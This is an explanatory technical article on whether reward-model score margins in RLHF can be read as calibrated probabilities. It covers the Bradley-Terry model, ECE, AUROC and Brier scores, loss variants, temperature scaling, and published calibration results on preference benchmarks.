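# Are reward model score margins trustworthy uncertainty estimates?

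## What is a score margin, and what would make it a trustworthy measure of uncertainty?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. The score margin is the difference between the scores it gives two responses to the same prompt. Researchers and engineers often read a larger margin as greater confidence. Scores of 3.1 and 2.9 suggest a close call, while scores of 6 and 1 suggest a clear one. Some teams use margins to decide which comparisons to recheck. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, lists the margin among the measures already in use. It adds that the margin covers uncertainty about which response people prefer, but not uncertainty about the scores themselves.

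### Preference pairs, reward models and judges

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response is better. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that labels may come from human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems or automatic checks, and that comparing is easier than grading. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick the better of two answers with confidence. Annotators often have more than two options. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers usually reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so slight and strong preferences get the same label.

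To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. They then train the model to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. A simpler use, best-of-N, samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N, whereas their size also affects training in RLHF.

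An LLM judge also compares or grades responses, but it is a general language model prompted or trained for the task. Under the prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the judge should consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. This kind of verdict has no margin, so anyone who wants a confidence level must get it another way, for instance by asking the judge for a percentage or by reading off the probability of the verdict among its possible outputs.

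### From margin to probability

The link between a margin and a probability comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Reward models work with the logarithm of strength, which can take any value. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the formula becomes

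P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a margin of 4 corresponds to odds of roughly 55 to 1.

Since the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the margins. Zhao proves this and concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. If a developer doubles every score, however, the rankings stay the same, but a margin of 1 becomes 2 and the implied probability rises from 73% to 88%. The size of a margin is therefore meaningful only if the scores are on the scale that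 the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and a developer can't tell from the rankings whether they are.

The formula also simplifies how people choose. Zhao describes it as a local approximation to a complex process in which labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values.

Some papers use "margin" for the gap between the ratings that annotators gave two responses, whereas the score margin comes from the trained model. Meta's Llama 2 team included this rating gap in the training loss, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

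### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

People who call a margin trustworthy may have any of three properties in mind.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the label favours, so it depends only on the sign of the margin. *RewardUQ* calls this share the win rate.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the margins, regardless of their values. It is high when correct predictions tend to have larger margins than wrong ones.

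Margins are calibrated if, among the pairs whose margins imply an 80% probability, about 80% turn out as predicted. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, explain this with weather forecasts. Among all the days a forecaster gives the same probability of rain, it should rain on that fraction of them.

Doubling all the scores doesn't change accuracy, because every margin keeps its sign, or discrimination, because the margins stay in the same order. But it can turn good calibration bad, or bad calibration good. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. For example, a model that is right on 95% of pairs but whose margins all lie near 1 is badly underconfident.

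Whether discrimination or calibration matters depends on how the margin is used. Someone who can recheck a tenth of a dataset and wants to find the most likely errors needs only discrimination, because rescaling the margins doesn't change which are smallest. Someone who wants to accept a comparison whenever the chance of error is below 5% needs calibration, because they would accept margins above about 2.9, and that threshold corresponds to a 5% chance of error only if the scale is right.

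Thies and colleagues computed calibration errors for the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of several responses, and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but not perfect, so a model can still do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### How to measure each property

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins by their stated probability. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that proved correct, and then they average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

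ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a reward model compares 200 pairs. On 100 of them the margin is about 2.2, which implies 90% confidence, and the model is right on 75. On the other 100 the margin is about 0.4, which implies 60% confidence, and the model is right on 60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the pairs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. This is above the ceiling of 0.05 that *RewardUQ* set when choosing training settings. The average also hides that all the miscalibration is in the high-confidence pairs, where a user who acts only on those pairs would expect one error in ten but get one in four.

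Preference datasets commonly list the chosen response first, so measuring how often the first response won would always give 100%. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by counting each pair in both orders, so that a predicted 90% for A over B also enters as 10% for B over A. Taking the model's higher-scoring response as the prediction, as in the example above, also avoids it.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for finding its errors. For example, a model that gives 70% to every pair and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero, because all the pairs fall in one bin and the gap in that bin is zero. But its confidence is the same on the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from tree-based classifiers, warns more generally that a predictor can reach a small calibration error by issuing uninformative probabilities,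 and recommends reporting other measures alongside calibration error.

The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right from wrong at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

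The Brier score and the log loss are broader measures of how good the probabilities are. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not. The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table shows all the measures for three invented models.

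| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% confident on every pair, right on 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% confident on half the pairs, right on 90% of those; 50% confident on the rest, right on 50% | 70% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| 90% confident on half the pairs, right on 75% of those; 60% confident on the rest, right on 60% | 67.5% | 0.075 | 0.59 | 0.225 | 0.664 |

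Accuracy and ECE cannot tell the top two models apart. The other three measures can.

The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that a learner minimises its expected loss under such a rule only by predicting the true probabilities. Reward-model training minimises the log loss on preference pairs, which is the main reason to expect the margins to be calibrated.

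*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the standard partition of the Brier score to Murphy in 1973. It has three parts: the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves, the resolution (how far the model separates easier cases from harder ones) and the reliability (how far its probabilities miss the observed frequencies). For the third model in the table, outcome uncertainty contributes 0.2194, resolution subtracts 0.0056 and reliability adds 0.0112 because the model is overconfident, which makes 0.225. Since reliability adds more than resolution subtracts, a model that gave every pair a flat 67.5% would have had a slightly better Brier score, 0.219, with no ability to separate easier pairs from harder ones.

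This mixture is a drawback for measuring calibration alone. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists it as a weakness of both the log loss and the square root of the Brier score, and notes that neither can be perfect without perfect accuracy. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model can have an expected Brier score below 0.21. Comparing Brier scores across datasets with different amounts of disagreement is therefore misleading.

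The same review describes the log loss as unstable when there are outliers or wrong labels. Preference data contain plenty of wrong labels. If a model puts a margin of 10 behind a response and the label goes the other way, that single pair adds about 10 to the total log loss, while its contribution to the Brier total cannot exceed 1. (Some authors sum the squared error over both possible outcomes, which doubles every Brier score in a two-way comparison, so published figures need checking before anyone compares them.)

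Errors can also cancel in an average. Suppose a reward model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 coding pairs and 100 chat pairs, and gets 65 of the coding pairs and 95 of the chat pairs right. Its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, but a developer who uses it for code gets only 65% accuracy. Giving unlike cases the same probability adds an error called grouping loss, which can be larger than the error from miscalibration. In a worked example in *Random Forest Calibration*, an expected Brier loss of 0.38 consists of 0.005 from miscalibration, 0.025 from grouping and 0.35 from randomness that no predictor could remove. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, notes that ECE is still widely used although several papers argue against it, and grants that it may simply be easy, intuitive and good enough for most purposes.

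### What counts as correct

All of these measures compare a prediction with a label. In preference data, the label may be one annotator's choice, the majority's choice, or a fact that someone can check.

The calibrated margin depends on what "correct" means. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first of two poems. If "correct" means the choice of one reader picked at random, the calibrated probability is 70% and the calibrated margin is about 0.85. If it means the majority verdict of five readers picked at random, the first poem wins about 84% of the time and the margin should be about 1.6. If it means the majority of all readers, the first poem is certain to win and no finite margin is large enough. A reward model whose margins are calibrated to individual annotators will therefore look underconfident when tested against majority votes.

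A margin can also have the wrong sign when judged against checkable facts. Suppose two responses solve an arithmetic problem, and 70% of annotators prefer the more fluent one, which is wrong. A margin of 0.85 in its favour is perfectly calibrated to the annotators' preferences, even though it favours the wrong answer. Lambert stresses that the chosen response in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that in some pairs both responses are right or both are wrong. In other datasets the label does depend on a fact. Developers can pair a correct mathematical solution with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g" with one that does not. The training formula is the same in every case, so the margin looks the same too. We can judge whether it is a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty only after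 specifying which kind of label it should predict.

Uncertainty also differs by source. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data, such as the 70-to-30 split over the poems. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited data or knowledge and would shrink with more of either, as when a reward model trained on English conversation compares two legal letters in Swahili. According to *RewardUQ*, under the standard Bradley-Terry assumptions, the probability computed from a margin accounts only for aleatoric uncertainty, and the scores behind it are single estimates with no error bars. A margin of 4 converts to 98% whether the model is comparing the Swahili letters or responses in an English conversation.

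## Why should training turn a margin into a probability, and what prevents it?

The case for reading a margin as a probability rests on the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which reward-model training minimises. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that m is the margin in A's favour. The average loss on this pair is then

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

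where σ is the logistic function, so σ(m) is the probability that the margin implies. The slope of this expression with respect to m is σ(m) − p. If the implied probability is below p, a larger margin lowers the loss, and if it is above p, a smaller margin does. The minimum lies where the two are equal, at m = log(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds of the human preference. When 70% of annotators prefer A, the best margin is 0.85 and the average loss is 0.611. A margin of 0 costs 0.693 and a margin of 2 costs 0.727, so the loss penalises too much confidence as well as too little.

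*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the general result that a strictly proper scoring rule, used as a loss, has a single optimum over the whole population, whereas ECE does not. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that calibrated uncertainty "comes for free" when a developer trains against the target distribution with a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy. They exclude judges built from general-purpose language models from this claim.

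### What the guarantee requires

The developer needs enough labels that the average loss in the data matches the average over all annotators. The model must be able to represent the right margins, and training must reach the minimum of the log loss, with nothing else influencing the result. The training pairs and labels must come from the same distribution as the comparisons people will use the model for.

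Even a large network may be unable to produce the right margins, because a reward model scores each response separately. The margin of A over C must therefore equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, those two margins should each be about 0.85. The margin of A over C is then about 1.69, which implies that 84% of annotators prefer A to C. If only 70% do, or if most prefer C, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

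*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a population of annotators for which the margins do add up. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the Thurstone model. Choosing the wrong one of these two models can cause only a small error. Suppose the difference is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and three responses have true values one unit apart. Annotators prefer each response to the one below it 84% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.67 under the logistic model. Adding the two margins gives a 96.6% preference for the best response over the worst, while the true figure is 97.7%.

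Sun and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for neural networks. If the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed numerical representation of the text, and training comes close enough to the best possible fit, the margins converge on the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows. The error bound is loosest where preferences are lopsided. An error of one percentage point in the probability changes the margin by 0.04 near 50%, but by 0.7 between 98% and 99%.

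Even carefully prepared training data can fail the requirement that it resemble later use. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators usually compared each pair. The team averaged the three most similar answers, removed the 10% of tasks where even those answers were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. For example, a pair with two votes for "A is slightly better" and one for "B is slightly better" was excluded because its average rounds to zero. The filtering raised agreement between annotators considerably, but it also removed many of the close calls that teach a model to give small margins. A model that fits the remaining labels well will therefore look overconfident when tested on unfiltered votes.

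### Margins that grow without limit

Developers seldom know the share p for a given pair. Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling each response typically appears in only one comparison. They contrast this with a chatbot leaderboard where 130 language models were compared 1.7 million times, so each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A single label gives an observed share of either 100% or 0%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. For one pair on its own, a larger margin therefore always lowers the loss, which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches zero.

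Margins stay moderate when the network has to treat similar pairs alike. If it cannot tell 100 pairs apart, and 70 of the labels favour one kind of response, the best it can do is give them all a margin of 0.85, which implies a probability of 70%. A network that can memorise individual labels can instead give each pair a margin whose sign matches its label, and keep enlarging all 100 margins. If it then treats each new pair like the most similar pair it has memorised, it favours the popular kind of response 70% of the time and agrees with a new annotator on only 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though its margins imply near certainty.

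Data are separable if some setting of the model puts every training pair in the right order. Once the model reaches such a setting, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves this for losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", showing that once a model places every training example in its correct category, enlarging the scores and the category boundaries together always reduces the loss, so no finite solution is optimal. The same reasoning applies to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, because −log σ(m) falls as a positive margin m grows.

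On separable data, the size of the margins therefore depends on when the developer stops training and on regularisation (any penalty that discourages large weights or scores). Regularisation can also make the margins too small. For a pair with a true preference of 90%, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared margin reduces the margin that minimises the loss from 2.20 to 1.24, which implies a probability of only 78%.

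Sun and colleagues summarise a related argument from Azar and colleagues (2023), that the Bradley-Terry assumption can cause harmful overfitting in direct preference optimisation when the sampled preferences are deterministic. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If every sampled annotator prefers A, then p is 1 and no finite margin is large enough. With one label per pair, every sample is unanimous, even when the wider population is split 60 to 40. In RLHF, the same problem can overcome the penalty that normally keeps a language model close to its starting point. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to one.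 The odds of A over B therefore change by a factor of e^(margin/β). With β equal to 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds by 7 and a margin of 10 multiplies them by 22,000. If the margin can grow without limit, the probability of B goes to zero at any fixed β.

Very large margins do occur on wrong answers. Afsharrad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on preference data with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. The model made 433 errors, with an average margin of 3.8 in favour of the wrong response and some margins as large as 20. Interpreted as log-odds, a margin of 20 means odds of 485 million to one. Their method, which uses graded labels and penalises large category boundaries, made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5 and none above 2.5. They describe this as much better calibration. Their model is more accurate,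 but its smaller margins may partly reflect a smaller scale. Dividing all of the first model's scores by eight would also reduce its largest wrong margins to 2.5, without correcting any errors.

### Scores from different prompts

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the margins unchanged, so the preference data do not determine the absolute level of the scores for each prompt. A rule such as "accept any response that scores above 5" therefore does not correspond to a definite probability, even if every margin is perfectly calibrated.

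Balashankar and colleagues examined the calibration of a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each of 10 random test prompts, they generated 100 responses with a reference language model and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts, the points lay far from the straight line that the paper defines as perfect calibration, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt.

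In this test, calibration has a different meaning that does not involve human preferences. A response's score is calibrated if it equals the share of reference responses that the reward model ranks below that response. Even a reward model with perfect Bradley-Terry margins would usually fail, because the Bradley-Terry model does not require scores to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result is evidence that the same score can correspond to very different ranks on different prompts, but it does not show whether a margin that implies 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

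To fix this, they replace each score with its rank among the reference responses. Ranks are comparable across prompts in one respect, because 0.9 always means better than 90% of what the reference model produces. With 100 reference responses, their error bound puts the estimated rank within 0.14 of the true one with 95% probability, and computing the ranks took about 29% of total training time. At the same distance from the starting model, language models trained on these ranks won more comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained with the other methods tested. But ranks discard the size of the margin, so two responses with neighbouring ranks may be almost equal in quality or far apart.

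Another way to fix the levels is to collect comparisons across prompts, in which an annotator judges whether one answer suits its question better than another answer suits a different question. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory does not require both responses to share a prompt. They also show that, under fairly general assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes the comparisons easier to label correctly.

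### Losses that change what the margin means

Many developers modify the log loss to account for how strongly annotators prefer a response. Wang and colleagues compared three versions on the same data, with strength labels of 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The regular version is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The margin version, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts the strength k from the score margin m before applying the logistic function, giving −log σ(m − k). The scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, giving −k log σ(m).

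Subtracting a required margin in the loss inflates the fitted margins. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A and every label carries a required margin of 1. If m is A's score minus B's, the loss is −log σ(m − 1) when the label favours A and −log σ(−m − 1) when it favours B. The average loss is lowest when 0.9 × σ(1 − m) equals 0.1 × σ(1 + m), which happens at a margin of about 3.1. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that margin to a probability of 96%, rather than 90%. The table shows the implied probability for other required margins, assuming annotators on both sides report the same strength of preference.

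| Required margin | Implied probability when 60% prefer A | Implied probability when 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (regular loss) | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 68% | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 91% | 99% |

With strength labels, the required margin varies from pair to pair. A user would need those labels to work backwards from the fitted margin to the true level of support, and nobody has them for new responses. For example, a fitted margin of 2.3 corresponds to 60% support if all the preferences are strong and about 82% if they are all slight.

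Weighting the loss by preference strength can even reverse the margin's sign. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A slightly, with weight 1, and 40% prefer B strongly, with weight 3. The total weight is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the best margin is log(0.6 / 1.2), or −0.69. That margin implies a 33% probability that people choose A, although 60% of annotators prefer it. Wang and colleagues note that this loss is like sampling strongly labelled pairs more often. If all the annotators of a pair report the same strength, the weights cancel and the ordinary log-odds remain the best margin. A developer who cares about how much people gain or lose may want strong preferences to count for more, but the margin then measures weighted support and no longer predicts how often people choose A.

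Higher accuracy can hide this change of meaning. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the regular and margin versions both scored 91.5 on RewardBench and the scaled version scored 92.7. Later work with smaller models did not confirm this ranking. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained on the same family of data, the margin version beat the scaled one with Llama-3.1-8B (80.2 against 75.7), but the scaled version won with Mistral-7B (80.0 against 74.9). These scores measure accuracy, so they cannot be used to judge which loss gives the best probabilities.

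Another option is to train on soft labels, which replace "A is better" with a target probability, for example 95% for a significantly better response and 65% for a negligibly better one. This stops the margins from growing without limit, because the loss for a 95% target is lowest at a margin of 2.9. But the developer chooses the targets, and if only 80% of annotators would agree with the labels given a 95% target, a model that matches its targets exactly is overconfident. Afsharrad and colleagues make the same criticism of required margins and strength weights, which developers also set by hand, without a model of how people assign grades.

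Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data, and it needs a different formula to convert a margin into a probability. Suppose the learned boundaries around "about equal" are −0.5 and 0.5, and the margin is 2. The probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(2 − 0.5), or 82%, with 11% for a tie and 8% for B. The plain Bradley-Terry formula would give 88% for A.

The required margin can also depend on the model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for role-playing chatbots and sets the required margin for each pair by how much more likely the chosen response's text is under the model than the rejected one's. It reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary loss in ranking preferences. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the required margin, so for a given required margin, the best margin equals the log-odds plus the required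 margin. A user who reads the margin alone as log-odds would be overconfident whenever the preferred text is already more likely under the model.

### Repairing the scale after training

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct margins that are too large or too small overall. It works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled pairs that played no part in training and that resemble the pairs on which people will use the margins.
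2. Compute the reward model's margin for each of these pairs.
3. Find the single positive number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest average log loss when it divides every margin.
4. From then on, divide each new margin by T before applying the logistic function.

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose that half the held-out pairs have a margin of 4 and half have a margin of 2. The formula gives probabilities of 98% and 88%, but the model is right on only 80% and 67% of these pairs. Dividing the margins by a temperature of 2.9 reduces them to 1.38 and 0.69, which correspond to the observed accuracies.

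Step 3 uses the log loss because uninformative probabilities can have an ECE of zero. If a developer counted each pair in both orders and chose the temperature T to minimise ECE, they could pick an enormous T, which would move every probability to 50% and the ECE to zero. The log loss would be 0.693, the same as for guessing.

Temperature scaling leaves the signs and order of the margins unchanged, so it cannot improve accuracy or AUROC. It fails when larger margins are less reliable than smaller ones. Suppose that pairs with a margin of 4 are right 70% of the time and pairs with a margin of 2 are right 80% of the time. The best temperature is about 3.2, which gives the first group 78% confidence and the second 65%. Average confidence is then close to average accuracy, but the less reliable group still has the higher confidence. Temperature scaling also doesn't reveal individual confident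 errors. If a wrong pair has a margin of 10, a temperature of 2.5 reduces the margin to 4, which still implies 98% confidence, and the pair still ranks above every pair that had a smaller margin.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI systems whose reliability is uneven, lists temperature scaling alongside more flexible methods such as isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. Practitioners often fit these corrections separately for each domain and type of query. Separate temperatures can change the order of pairs from different domains. If the temperature is 4 for coding and 1 for chat, a coding margin of 3 becomes 0.75 and falls below a chat margin of 1. The order within each domain stays the same, and each domain needs its own labelled pairs.

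Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much a correction after training can recover. They froze the margins of three reward models, one trained with required margins, one with strength weights and one with soft labels, and fitted boundaries that converted each margin into a grade. On 448 held-out pairs, the best of the three gave the exact grade for 16% and came within one grade for 49%. A model that learned scores and boundaries together reached 30% and 73%. Fitting new boundaries doesn't change the order of the margins, so it cannot correct pairs whose margins are in the wrong order.

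### When the order of the scores is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't need probabilities. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. The response with the highest score then also has the highest true reward, even if the differences between scores don't match the differences in true reward. They conclude that correct ordering is enough for choosing the best response, without calibration, and that predicting calibrated probabilities is potentially a harder problem.

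They use this result to justify a simpler training method, in which an ordinary classifier learns to predict, one response at a time, whether a response was chosen or rejected. Its log-odds serve as the score. These scores can rank responses correctly but still have the wrong margins. Suppose three responses have true Bradley-Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The best response wins 93% of its comparisons and the middle one wins 50%, so the classifier's scores for them are 2.6 and 0. The margin of 2.6 implies that the best response beats the middle one 93% of the time, but the true figure is 88%.

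This error is harmless for best-of-N, but it affects RLHF because the trained policy depends on e^(score/β). Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different language models under the same training settings.

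## On familiar data, are larger margins more often right?

To test a reward model's margins, researchers take pairs that people have labelled, group them by the size of the margin and plot the model's accuracy in each group. If accuracy rises with the margin, the margins discriminate to some degree between the model's right and wrong choices. If the points also lie on the logistic curve, the margins are calibrated. The model should do best on familiar data, meaning pairs from the same source as its training pairs or from standard benchmarks.

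Accuracy should rise with the margin because a reward model reverses a pair only if its error outweighs the true difference between the two responses. If the errors in its margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it reverses 31% of pairs whose true difference is 0.5, but only about 0.1% of pairs whose true difference is 3. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this idea on synthetic data by spacing the true scores evenly, which widens the smallest gaps without changing the order. Models trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked more pairs correctly, especially on the closest pairs and when training data were scarce.

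Users, however, see only the fitted margin, which includes the error. If errors are about equally large on all pairs, a larger fitted margin is still more likely to have the right sign. But if errors are much larger on some kinds of pairs, the largest margins may come from those pairs.

### Accuracy at each size of margin

Anthropic ran an early test on models that are now several generations old. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot responses, then plotted accuracy against the margin. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their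 margins implied. The team typically trained for only one pass over the data, which may have helped, because a model that sees each label once has little opportunity to memorise it and inflate the margin.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores could be trusted to predict how often people would prefer one response to another, but only for responses like those in the training data and for scores within the range they had tested. Accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly. Some of this drop is expected even from a calibrated model, since two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, so they are close calls. They suggest that accuracy also fell because good responses are harder to tell apart and because the training data contained few of them.

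Later studies also found that accuracy rises with the margin, but it did not always follow the logistic curve as closely. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) repeats the plot on HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, and on a proprietary dataset. An ordinary reward model followed the curve less closely than the paper's modified version. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that accuracy rose with the margin for a reward model that compared summaries. The paper calls this plot "calibration", but a positive correlation between margin and accuracy shows only discrimination. A model would show the same correlation if its accuracy rose from 55% to 65% while its margins implied a rise from 60% to 99%.

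In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 examples from real conversations, using a language model to infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was, on a four-level scale. The score is the expected satisfaction level, between 1 and 4, so a margin of 0.2 is a fifth of a level. On the medium-difficulty pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark of better and worse responses, accuracy rose steadily as they discarded pairs with small margins. Keeping only margins above 0.2 retained about half the pairs and gave 87% accuracy. Overall accuracy was 77.0% for the smaller model and 78.4% for the larger, so accuracy on the discarded half must have been about 67% to 70%. Even knowing only whether each margin is above 0.2 gives an AUROC of about 0.63 for predicting whether the model ranked the pair correctly.

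Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 0.028 for their model and 0.088 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. They first converted margins to probabilities with Platt scaling, which multiplies each margin by one fitted number and adds another before applying the logistic function. They fitted the two numbers on half of the benchmark and measured the ECE on the other half. The result is therefore useful to someone who has labelled pairs from the same source, but it doesn't show that the raw margins were on the right scale. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the raw margins, would have converted a margin of 0.2 to a probability of just 55%, and the largest possible margin, 3, to 95%.

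A low ECE after rescaling can also hide poor discrimination. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluates an open model that judges responses, which is not a Bradley-Terry reward model, on six public benchmarks. The judge's accuracy was close to chance, and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 to 40 percentage points. Rescaling with a single temperature corrected the average confidence and reduced the ECE from 0.235–0.402 to 0.032–0.062. But the AUROC ranged from 0.487 to 0.609, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, and on some benchmarks no better. On five of the six benchmarks, none of the three methods tested found a confidence level above which the judge would make at most 10% errors.

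### Are better reward models better calibrated?

Thies and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry reward models on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2. They excluded two models trained by quantile regression, because their outputs can't be interpreted as Bradley-Terry scores. They also left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several responses can be correct. Each remaining prompt has four responses, one of which is labelled correct.

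With four responses, a single margin no longer determines the probability. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to this case:

P(response i is best) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

If one response leads each of the other three by 2 points, it has a 71% probability of being the best of the four and an 88% probability of being better than any given one of them.

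Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities of all four responses to every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed each model's ECE. They then compared the models' ranking by ECE with their accuracy. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and this tendency was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the individual categories, it was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a model detects off-topic responses, and weakest for Math and for Precise IF, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions.

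They suggest that quality varies more gradually in Focus and Safety, so a model's confidence can follow it. A mathematical solution or a response to a precise instruction can fail completely because of one small error, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly, because it relates each model's calibration on the benchmark to its accuracy in a category. A direct test would measure calibration on the mathematics prompts alone to see whether margins are less reliable there.

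Accuracy and calibration could also be correlated across the leaderboard even if no model's margins help to find its own errors. Suppose two models are both 90% confident in their top choices on average, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The first has the smaller calibration gap because it is more accurate. If many reward models are overconfident and have similar average confidence, the more accurate ones will also be better calibrated.

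The paper's chart shows ECE for only the ten best-calibrated models, so it gives little information about how poorly calibrated a typical model is. Pooling the probabilities for all four responses also makes the errors look smaller. Suppose a model always gives 97% to its top choice and 1% to each of the others, and its top choice is right 70% of the time. The gap for top choices is 0.27, but the pooled ECE is only 0.135, because three quarters of the pooled predictions are for the other responses, where the gap is 0.09.

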